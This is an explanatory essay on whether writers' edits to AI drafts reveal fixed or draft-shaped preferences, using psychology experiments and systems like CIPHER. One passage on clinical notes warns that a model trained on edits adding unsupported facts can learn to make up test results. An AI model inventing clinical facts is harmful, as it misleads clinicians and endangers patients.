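# Constructed preferences and learning what writers want from their edits to AI drafts

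## What an edit to an AI draft is taken to show

An AI writing assistant uses a large language model to draft an email or report from a short instruction. The person who asked for the draft edits what they dislike and uses the result. Gmail has an assistant called Help me write, and Google's help page advises people to include words like "formal" or "casual" in the request to get the tone they intend. The edits interest developers because people make them in the normal course of work and need the text to be good. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) contrasts edits on these grounds with the ratings that companies pay annotators to produce. A system that learns from edits might write drafts that need fewer of them, but whether it has learned what the writer prefers depends on what an edit shows.

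Suppose a writer wants an email asking her colleague Tom for an overdue report, and the AI assistant returns one of two drafts. The casual one reads, "Hey Tom, any sign of the report? It was due on Friday. Just ping it over when you can." The formal one reads, "Dear Tom, I am writing to enquire about the report, which was due on Friday. I would be grateful if you could forward it at your earliest convenience." On a formality scale from 0 (a text to a close friend) to 10 (a solicitor's letter), the casual email scores 2 and the formal one scores 8.

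She sees only one of them. If it is the casual email, she changes "Hey" to "Hi", "Just" to "Please" and "ping" to "send", which raises its formality to 3, and then she sends it. If it is the formal email, she changes "Dear" to "Hello", "enquire" to "ask" and "forward" to "send", which lowers its formality to 7, and then she sends it. Formality is a realistic thing to vary here, since one of the few preset revisions that Gmail offered before July 2026 was called Formalize, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026).

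The draft is the text the assistant offers, and the edit is the change from the draft to the text she keeps. Keeping the draft unchanged also counts as an edit, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit. Edit distance measures the size of the change as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, it is 3 for either of her emails. Counted in characters, it is larger, since changing "Hey" to "Hi" alone takes two steps (replacing the e and dropping the y). Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, count in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Whatever the unit, edit distance doesn't show the direction of the change, so her two possible edits score the same although one makes the email stiffer and the other makes it looser.

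Writers probably make few or no changes to most AI drafts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) told people to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their opinion, but people changed the text only 23% of the time. Most of those edits were minor, with a median similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. In a deployed product, Help me write, 70% of enterprise users took the suggestion, according to a company figure in Fortune (2026), though this does not measure how many reworded it afterwards.

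Some edits have little to do with preference. If the writer had added that the auditors arrive on Thursday, she would have supplied a fact that the assistant lacked. Such edits are common in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support, such as a recent test result. A model trained on such notes can learn to make up test results. Jeong and colleagues therefore separate personal habits (bullet points or prose, which abbreviations) from corrections that any clinician would want before training on the edits. This problem doesn't arise in the email to Tom, because both drafts contain the same facts and the writer changes only the tone.

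Someone still has to interpret the change. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a research system that drafts outreach emails, has a language model turn edits into notes on style. Its sample note records that the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," when first writing to a certain person about dates, and the system's instructions forbid the model to infer motives. The note only describes the edit, whereas "She prefers informal sign-offs" would interpret it, and an edit can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

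### Two readings of three changed words

On one reading, the writer had a preference before she saw any draft. She wanted an email with a formality of about 5, saw that the casual draft was at 2, and raised it to 3, which was good enough for a busy morning. She may instead have wanted exactly 3, and we can't tell which from one edit. Such a preference is latent because the writer is assumed to hold it already and the system cannot see it. Gao and colleagues conjecture that latent preferences drive people's edits, and their framework assumes one for each context in which someone writes.

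A latent preference can vary with the occasion. Gao and colleagues give the example of a person who likes an informal tone with family and a formal one with a colleague. They also allow that people may not be fully aware of everything they prefer, so a writer need not be able to state the preference. But treating an edit as evidence of a latent preference does assume that the preference existed before the draft and would have been the same if the writer had received a different draft.

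On the other reading, she wanted to get the report without souring things with Tom, and had no particular level of formality in mind. As she read the casual draft, a friendly nudge came to seem right, and she fixed the words that grated. If she had read the formal draft, a courteous request would have come to seem right, and she would have tidied that instead. In that case her preference was constructed, meaning that she formed it while working on the draft, partly from what the draft contained.

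The idea comes from psychology. In his 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people facing important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". He opens with a passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler that sets out three views of what a preference is. It might be like body temperature, which exists and which people report with some error, or like the multiplication table, which people simply know, or there might be nothing to report until somebody asks. The latent reading of edits is closest to the first view, since it treats an edit as a slightly unreliable measurement of a preference that already exists. It is unclear whether a short email to a colleague is complex or unfamiliar enough to fit Slovic's description, and the answer may differ between a new employee and someone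 who chases late reports every week.

Both readings can also be partly true. She may have been sure from the start that she wanted to be polite but not grovelling, which rules out both ends of the scale, and formed her preference within that range from the draft.

Writers may not be able to tell by introspection whether a preference was latent or constructed, because the experience might feel much the same either way. Participants who tried the email-writing system in *PersonaMail* (2026) sometimes felt that a passage was off without knowing how to fix it, and quickly found a version they liked once the system showed them alternatives. One said they had to "first think about what my intent really is" before modifying a text unaided. The participants may have recognised a latent preference that they could not put into words, or they may have constructed a new one in response to the alternatives.

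### What she "really" prefers

People who say that an edit reveals what a writer really prefers usually mean a draft-independent preference, one that stays the same whichever draft she is shown, and not just her satisfaction when she sends the text. But the term could refer to at least three things, and all three may differ for the email to Tom.

One is her unaided writing, the email she writes with no draft. Suppose she learned to write business letters from a strict first employer. Left alone, she types "Dear Tom, I note that the report due on Friday has not reached me", which is an 8. Unaided writing is very attractive as a standard because no draft has influenced it. But habit and skill shape it as well as taste, and she may use a stock phrase because it occurs to her first, without liking it much. So unaided writing is not quite the same as her uninfluenced preference, which is what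 she would have *wanted* had she seen no draft (whether that question always has a definite answer is a further problem).

Another is a stable choice, meaning that she picks the same finished text whichever draft she started from. We can test for this by giving her the casual draft on one occasion and the formal draft on another, and showing her the email at 3 and the email at 7 side by side each time she finishes editing. If she picks the 3 both times, she has a stable choice, and it is for a text far from anything she would have written herself. If she instead picks whichever email grew out of the draft she had just edited, she has no stable choice between these two.

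Later endorsement is her approval of the text on reflection, after she has written or sent it. The next morning Tom has not replied. She rereads "when you can", thinks it practically invited him to wait, and wishes she had sent something firmer, at about 5. Later endorsement can reflect things she overlooked while hurrying, but it can also reflect luck. If Tom had sent the report within the hour, she might not have regretted the same words. Unlike stable choice, later endorsement is not independent of the draft by definition. A person may come to approve of a casual email because she sent it.

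So the same woman writes at 8, chooses 3 and on reflection would have liked 5. The three numbers are consistent because writing a text, choosing one and living with one are different activities.

Experiments show a similar split. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions, edited an AI-written paragraph on each, and then said which of the two they preferred for communicating their opinion. In 63.0% of 4,503 cases they strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. The same people disliked the idea of AI making their political stance look more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average. Yet readers who did not know which paragraphs had involved AI found the stances in those paragraphs more extreme, by about four points on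 a 100-point scale.

That is good evidence that what people choose can differ from what they write unaided, at least for political paragraphs. It is weaker evidence for the other two points. Each writer saw only one AI paragraph per proposition, so we don't know whether they would have made the same choice with a different draft. And the acceptability question was about kinds of effect in general, not about whether a person regretted a particular text the next day. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for personal style among 81 people who edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. By a computer measure of style, the edited texts stayed closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing, but the participants often judged that the texts represented their style.

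Asking a writer directly what she prefers may not be reliable either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of situations and chose the one in which they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but their choices had followed the effort of composing the email, and urgency did not predict them. A rule based on what they said predicted 57.7% of the choices, modestly less than the 61.3% predicted by a rule based on what they did. The study concerns when people want a draft, not how it should sound, but it suggests that a writer's stated preference can differ from other evidence of what she wants.

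### Why it matters to a system that trains on edits

An assistant that learns from edits uses what it infers to write the next draft. Suppose the writer received the casual draft and sent the email at a formality of 3, and the assistant recorded that she likes to write to colleagues at about that level. The next time a report is late, the assistant drafts the email at 3 and she sends it unchanged, which looks like confirmation. The method of Gao and colleagues, for example, keeps its current description of the writer when an edit is small enough. If the first draft had been formal, the assistant could have recorded a 7 through the same steps, and that record would have seemed just as well confirmed.

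If she has a latent preference for 5 and bothers to edit, she will move drafts at 3 up and drafts at 7 down, and the two possible records will converge. If the drafts are forming her preference, nothing makes the records converge. Each accurately describes the preference she ends up with, and they differ because of which draft happened to come first. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues more generally that most work on matching AI systems to human preferences treats those preferences as a fixed target outside the system, whereas measuring a preference can help form it. The paper draws on a broad reading of psychology and social science, not on tests of writing tools, so it gives a reason to look for the effect in edits but doesn't show how large it is there.

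The three senses of "really prefers" also matter in practice because each calls for a different draft. For this writer, an assistant that imitates her unaided emails should offer an 8, one that aims at her stable choice should offer a 3, and one that waits for her considered opinion should offer a 5. Product descriptions do not always make clear which of these the assistant aims for. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announces drafts that match the tone and style of the user's "previously written emails", without specifying whether these include emails that began as AI drafts. Fyxer AI's *Do email drafts match my tone of voice?* claims that its assistant learns from sent emails and gets better at "sounding like you" as a customer uses it and sends edits. That may well be true for a customer who mostly writes alone. But if the writer accepts casual drafts for a few months,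 her sent folder will fill up with emails at 3, and an assistant that matched them perfectly would not sound like the emails she writes by herself.

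## How preferences are formed while people are being asked

If the writer had a preference about formality before she saw a draft, then different ways of asking about it, such as having her edit a draft or choose between two finished emails, should give the same answer. Theories of rational choice assume this, and psychologists call the assumption procedure invariance. Slovic's case for constructed preferences rests largely on experiments in which the answers differed, starting with experiments on bets.

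### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

Over many plays, the safe bet would pay an average of 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, almost the same as the long shot's 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

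Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask a higher price for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Hardly anyone asked more for the safe bet after choosing the long shot. The students didn't seem indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not their prices matched their choices.

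Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness, which should produce mistakes in both directions, could explain the results. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that students sometimes report the opposite of their true preference, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed frequencies then determine p(1 − p). For this experiment it comes to 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The closest possible case is p = 0.5, where students should choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher as often as they do the reverse, but the first pattern made up 42.5% of the answers and the second 3.1%.

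Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price an attractive bet, a person starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is rough and usually too small for a long shot, so the $16 prize pulls the price up. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting amount and can compare odds with odds and prize with prize. One student said his valuation of a long shot changed because "it wasn't being compared with something". The effect was weaker in a second experiment, where students named the most they would pay for a bet and overpriced the long shots less.

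In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed those eleven and pressed them to make their answers consistent. Six changed something after a little persuasion, three changed only when they saw how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

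Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen an almost certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600, but priced the first bet at 400 and the second at 550. Lichtenstein showed him how these answers could lose him points. He would buy the riskier bet from her for 550, swap it for the safer one he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401, leaving him with no bets and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem immediately and laughed, but he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. He would have to lower the 550 to 399, and he wouldn't really sell the bet for that. He also wouldn't be happier playing the riskier bet. He seems to have made two judgements that each felt right at the time, with no single ranking behind them.

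When people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, the choice may be their real preference and the price a mistake. Slovic describes a later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in which people also compared each bet with a fixed sum of money. If someone prices a long-shot bet at $6 but takes $5 in cash over playing it, the price is too high by the standard of their own choices. Overpricing of this kind accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. But Slovic points out that this doesn't make the choices the true preference. We could equally say that people are too cautious when they choose.

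The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that people choosing between options rely on whichever consideration matters most, since that is easy to justify, while people adjusting a figure have to make a trade-off.

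Editing a draft seems more like pricing a bet than choosing between two bets, because the writer starts from a text and adjusts it. Someone picking between two finished emails can compare them directly. So a writer's edits might lead to one email and her choice to another, even if she hasn't changed her mind.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The most people will pay for a product can also depend on an unrelated number. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might decide a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56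 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suppose that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. She would turn down the ordinary bottle at $40, which is outside her range, but at $25 she could answer either way. If she happens to say yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and the rare bottle must now be worth more than $25 to her. Her later purchases would look sensible to an observer, because she pays more for better wine. But if she had started from $10, her later prices could have been just as orderly and much lower.

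Participants might still have been guessing at market prices, so Ariely and colleagues repeated the test with something that has no market price. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and gave the rest no price. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The average was 60 cents after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 44 cents with no price, so most of the difference came from the high figure. Everyone had just heard the sound, so ignorance of what they were pricing is unlikely to explain the result. In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers suggest that people may not know whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

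If drafts work like these prices, a consistent record of edits is poor evidence of a latent preference. Suppose the writer's first few drafts are casual, and she settles on a formality of 3 for emails to colleagues and 5 for emails to directors. If those drafts had been formal, she might have settled on 7 and 9. In both cases she is more formal with directors, and an assistant could predict the formality of her next email quite well. She might have already preferred to be more formal with directors, while the overall level came from the drafts.

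The size of the anchoring effect is less certain than the keyboard prices suggest, since each fifth contained only about 11 students. When the economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a version of the noise experiment in 2014, they found a much weaker effect. They also explained why striking first results call for caution. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80% of the true ones but also pass 5% of the false ones by chance. Then 80 true and 45 false hypotheses pass, so more than a third of the positive results are wrong. Ariely and colleagues ran six experiments, so their finding doesn't rest on one lucky result, but it would be a mistake to expect a casual draft to move a writer as far as the digits moved keyboard prices. The evidence for preference reversals is stronger, because sceptical researchers have reproduced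 them many times.

### How a starting point could shape a preference

Ariely and colleagues deliberately do not explain how seeing an anchor affects the price a person names. Psychologists have several explanations, with different implications for drafts.

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug typically ask about twice as much for it as other people would give up to get one. In this theory, people work out a value by asking themselves questions one at a time and recalling answers from memory. An owner first asks "Why keep the mug?" and then "Why take the money?", while someone without a mug starts with the money. Recalling answers to the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second, so the first question yields more reasons, and the value depends on the balance of reasons. Johnson and colleagues removed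 the gap between owners and non-owners just by having people answer the questions in a different order.

A casual draft of the email to Tom might lead the writer to think first of reasons to be relaxed with him. She remembers that they get on and that he has had a busy month. When she then looks for reasons to be firm, she has more trouble remembering that he was also late in March. A formal draft might reverse the order. If drafts affect people this way, it might help to have her list the reasons for a firm email before she sees a casual draft.

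An anchor may also affect which memories come to mind. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued in 1997 that when people consider whether an answer is above or below some value, they first test whether it could be that value, and so they recall evidence that fits. This evidence is then easier to recall when they give their own answer. A writer reading the formal email might wonder whether Tom would find it normal, and think of the stiff emails he has sent her. If she is making the rough adjustment that Lichtenstein and Slovic describe and stops too soon, more time to edit should bring her closer to the email she wants. But if the draft has changed what she remembers about Tom, she could spend twenty minutes on the email and still be working from one-sided evidence.

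A draft may also act as a reference point. In an experiment Jack Knetsch published in 1989, people who received one of two items at random and could trade it for the other tended to keep what they had. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. If a draft contains "at your earliest convenience", a loss-averse writer would keep the phrase because the courtesy lost by cutting it counts for more than the brevity gained. If the draft doesn't contain it, the same writer would leave it out because the brevity lost by adding it counts for more than the courtesy gained. Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson argue in *Choice by value encoding and value construction* that people register the losses first and then compare the options in a lopsided way, which distorts how they value each feature and what they choose.

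Loss aversion complicates the contrast between latent and constructed preferences. A writer with a fixed, latent taste for courtesy and brevity and a fixed dislike of losses could still send different emails when she starts from different drafts. In that case the draft changes her choice without forming her taste. The second step that Willemsen and colleagues describe is closer to construction, because the value she puts on courtesy shifts as she compares options. Simon (2008) similarly notes that people often change their preferences while making a decision.

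The experiments behind these explanations mostly concern mugs, money and factual guesses. They make it plausible that AI drafts affect writers' preferences, but only experiments with AI drafts can measure that effect.

### Swapped choices that people do not notice

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of AI answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people making such choices notice when someone changes them. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, they saw a new page with the answer they had selected and a request to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

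Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases, or 9%. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. The detection rate was close to the 13% in an earlier experiment in which researchers swapped photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a reply that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

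These people may still have had a preference when they first chose. A person can choose a paragraph for a good reason and a few seconds later forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs it was, particularly if only one is on the screen. Their explanations fitted the swapped answer in 42 cases (21%), were too vague to fit either answer in 71 (35.5%), and fitted the answer they had originally chosen in 69 (34.5%). Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact figures are slightly uncertain, but the last group suggests that people often retained part of their original judgement even though they didn't object to the swap. Wu didn't ask people to choose between the same pairs again, which would have tested more directly whether they had a stable preference.

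The experiment does show that people can readily explain a choice they didn't make. So if an assistant asks the writer why she changed "ping" to "send", her answer may be a poor guide to what went on when she changed it. Believing they made a choice may also affect what people choose later. Wu cites research with faces in which people's later choices were consistent with a swapped choice. That fits the idea that people treat past decisions as precedents, including decisions they only believe they made.

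Writers may be less prone to choice blindness than Wu's participants. Someone who has just reworded an email to a colleague has worked on the text and will have to deal with its consequences, so she would probably notice if the assistant put "Hey" back.

### From no opinion to a genuine preference

People may also answer a question when they have no preference. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and have found that people asked the same political question months apart sometimes answer almost at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place the ratings that people give to AI answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes are at one end and carry no information about what the person values. Constructed preferences are in the middle and carry some, because they show which considerations the person weighed at the time. Genuine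 preferences are at the other end, and even these can be more or less settled. Ratings that result from misreading the task are a separate problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose placing a rating on the spectrum by testing its consistency. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the person rates the same item at another time, when the item's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the order of the options changes. It should also fit the person's ratings of other items that involve the same values.

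Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these tests on two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, where people rated conversations with AI systems on a 100-point scale, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of cases. The researchers looked at 44 cases in which the scores differed by that much even though the exchanges were identical. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

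These percentages describe ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. They also depend on the researchers' view of what a person could have a preference about. For example, the researchers classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they could see nothing in it to prefer.

In the other collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

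Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. This suggests that inconsistency doesn't simply average out, but the remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who marks nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which may account for part of the difference in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better-trained models.

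The consistency tests have a more basic limitation. If coherent arbitrariness is right, a person whose first answer came from an arbitrary anchor may answer very consistently from then on. She would pass a test that repeats the question a month later, even though a different anchor would have led her to different answers. Researchers have to vary what people see first to detect this, which for edits means varying the draft.

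A writer's edits to a single email can reflect no preference, a preference formed while reading, or a long-held one. She may not care whether the email opens with "Hi" or "Hello", decide how friendly to be as she reads, and have hated the word "ping" for years. Leaving a sentence unchanged is especially hard to interpret, since she may like it or have no opinion about it.

### Discovered and inherent preferences

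The economist Charles Plott interpreted unstable answers differently. In a 1996 essay, he argued that people discover their preferences through practice. In his account, people respond impulsively and inconsistently to a new task, and most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants were at this stage. As people repeat the task, with something at stake and feedback on the results, their choices become more consistent and come to reflect what they really want.

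Plott had earlier tried to get rid of preference reversals himself. According to Slovic, Plott and David Grether listed 13 possible flaws in the original experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and designed new experiments to avoid these flaws. The reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of people, and still found reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who were presumably used to betting. For one pair of bets, Slovic reports, 87% of the patrons who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

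But two later teams eliminated the reversals by using markets in which people faced the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. This supports Plott, because it shows that practice with feedback can eliminate reversals when money alone did not. It doesn't show that people found a preference they had from the start, because someone who loses money whenever two of her answers conflict has good reason to remember the first and match it. The student in the interview could have stopped his losses by pricing the long shot at 399, even though he didn't believe in that figure.

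Plott's view would have much stronger support if practised people ended up with the same preferences whatever their starting point. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with the noise didn't reduce the effect of the anchor, which counts against his view, though the weaker effect in the 2014 replication makes this evidence less convincing.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher whose own experiments had helped show that context affects choices, argued in 2008 that the constructed view had gone too far. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on context and may lie dormant until they meet something that suits them. Experiments on construction can easily miss these preferences because they often ask people to choose between similar options from a short description. A shopper may pick a medium pillow because it is between a soft one and a firm one. After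 a few nights she will know whether she likes it, regardless of what other pillows the shop had.

Simonson's argument seems strongest for features that a writer notices immediately and always reacts to the same way. If she removes "ping" from every draft that contains it, whether the rest is stiff or chatty, it would be odd to say that each draft led her to construct the dislike. The argument is less convincing for overall formality, since she might accept many levels and rarely sees them side by side.

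### When construction is strong and when it is weak

These views conflict less when applied to a particular person and task. Slovic was mainly describing hard or unfamiliar decisions, and Plott expects unstable answers from people who are new to a task.

Novelty matters because a person's answers can shift more easily when she has no precedents to go by. Someone in her first week at a company doesn't know how people there write to each other, and she may learn it from the first few AI drafts she sees. A manager who has chased late reports for ten years has many past emails to go by. But experience can preserve an arbitrary starting point as well as correct it, and if the manager learned the job with an AI assistant, her precedents may include its drafts.

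People are also more likely to construct preferences when their aims conflict. If a draft gets Tom's name wrong, the writer has no reason to keep the mistake and will correct it whatever else the draft contains. But she wants to be both firm and friendly, and no rule settles how much friendliness to give up for a little more firmness. In PRISM, the constructed preferences came mostly from questions about values, where a rater could reasonably judge the same answer in more than one way. The inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic exchanges were all non-attitudes. A simple, familiar email might therefore produce few constructed preferences simply because the writer doesn't care how it sounds.

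When people do care and their aims conflict, they may still choose consistently in extreme cases. The shopper with a range of $5 to $30 turns down the ordinary wine at $40 whichever number she saw first, and the writer will probably fix a grovelling draft. Economists can rank options despite framing partly because some choices stay the same when the context changes.

Practice seems to help most when feedback is quick and clear, and email provides little of that. If Tom sends the report, the writer may not know whether he did so because of the email's tone, because the auditors phoned him, or because he had just finished it. The markets that removed preference reversals charged people for every inconsistency, but a writer who sends a 3 on Monday and a 7 on Thursday loses no money. Even good feedback may not teach writers what they prefer. A charity worker who sends two versions of an appeal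 and counts the donations soon learns which one donors respond to, but she may still like the other one better.

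## How systems that learn from edits assume a fixed preference

An assistant that learns from edits cannot directly tell whether a writer's preference came before or after the draft, so its designers have to make an assumption. Gao and colleagues, who stated theirs openly, call their general framework PRELUDE, short for "preference learning from user's direct edits", and their own method within it CIPHER. Several later researchers have either adopted their set-up or reacted against it.

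CIPHER keeps a file of short descriptions of what the writer likes, such as "informal, no closing", and adds the relevant ones to the language model's instructions without changing the model itself. Misra and colleagues study the alternative, which is to retrain the model on the edits. Gao and colleagues chose descriptions because retraining a model for every user is expensive and a writer can read a description and correct it.

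### One round of CIPHER

Suppose the writer has used CIPHER for a few weeks and asks for the email to Tom. The context is her request plus anything else the system can see, such as her calendar. CIPHER turns the context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches its file for the past contexts with the most similar numbers. Gao and colleagues tried retrieving one and five. If CIPHER retrieves several, the language model condenses the descriptions attached to them into one, say "brief and friendly". The model then writes the draft under an instruction to follow the description.

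After the writer edits the draft, CIPHER measures the edit distance between the two versions. Its goal is to keep the total edit distance over all rounds as low as possible. If the distance for this round is above a set threshold, the language model compares the two versions and proposes a new description that would explain the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used, because a model that has to explain a tiny edit tends to conclude that the writer has no preference. Either way, CIPHER stores the description with the context so it can use it for similar requests.

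In the first round the file is empty, so the model writes in its default style. If the writer sends that draft unchanged, CIPHER stores an empty description, and the model will probably draft her next email of this kind in the default style too. The file would look the same whether she likes that style or doesn't care.

Gao and colleagues assume that in each round the user has a latent preference "that drives the user to perform all edits", and that she will make as few edits as possible if the system infers this preference correctly. They note in a footnote that some edits may remain, since a model may follow a correct description of the preference badly and a user may make edits that don't fit her own preference.

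PRELUDE assumes that a writer's latent preference f depends on the context x but not on the draft y. The draft can still affect the email she sends, because she leaves alone whatever already suits her, but it can't affect what she wants. If she constructs her preference, f depends on both x and y.

That is a bigger change than it looks, because the system writes y using its own guess at f. It is supposed to guess her preference before it drafts, but part of that preference forms only after she has read the draft. More than one guess could then turn out to be right, so a 3 and a 7 could each seem confirmed for the same writer.

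Gao and colleagues concede that a preference may vary with context, escape the user's full awareness, change over time, or depend on information the system lacks. CIPHER handles variation with context by retrieving descriptions from similar occasions. It has no comparable way to handle change over time, because it picks descriptions by similarity alone and an old one can count as much as a recent one. The list of concessions doesn't include preferences that depend on the draft itself. Every kind it does include could exist before the writer sees a draft. For example, a writer who has become more formal since her promotion still knows, or could know, how formal she wants to be before she sees the draft of today's email.

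### Testing CIPHER on a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. Their simulated user was a language model, GPT-4, which edited the drafts according to preferences the experimenters had written, one for each of nine kinds of document. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief, with bullet points and parallel structure. Emails to friends about a personal problem had to be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. GPT-4 was always given the preference that applied, while CIPHER had to infer it from the edits.

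In each round GPT-4 first judged whether the draft satisfied the preference, and rewrote it only if it didn't. The experimenters added the judging step because GPT-4 always changed something when simply told to edit, even if the draft already satisfied the preference.

Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER cut total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant given the true preference every time cut it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER achieved most of the possible reduction for emails but much less for summaries.

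Gao and colleagues also checked whether each inferred description was closer to the right preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document. The version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits on emails passed this check in only 36% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed in 49% but needed about 50% more editing. The results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the two versions is uncertain. An assistant can evidently save a lot of editing without identifying the preference behind the edits, even when the experimenters know that there is one.

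Two small follow-ups on summaries used human participants. In one, the researchers told seven acquaintances to assume they preferred a particular style from the researchers' list, then had them compare pairs of summaries. The majority favoured CIPHER's summary over the best rival method's in 73.3% of pairs. In the other, three people edited 20 summaries to fit a given style, leaving alone any that already fitted. They made no changes to 60% of CIPHER's summaries, or to 76.7% of those from a model given the correct style description. They still edited nearly a quarter of the summaries written from the correct description, perhaps because people disagree about what a word like "immersive" requires.

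These tests show that CIPHER can learn enough from a writer's edits to save her work if her preference is fixed, but they can't show that real writers have fixed preferences. The experimenters wrote each preference before the first draft and gave it to GPT-4 again in every round, so no draft could have changed it. The human participants were playing a part, and their instructions fixed their preferences too.

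The fall in editing doesn't show whether writers have latent preferences or form them from the drafts they read, either. A real writer who formed her preferences from the drafts would also edit less over 200 rounds. Her edits might even shrink faster, since she would be warming to the assistant's style while it adapted to hers. Only varying the draft could distinguish her from a writer with a latent preference.

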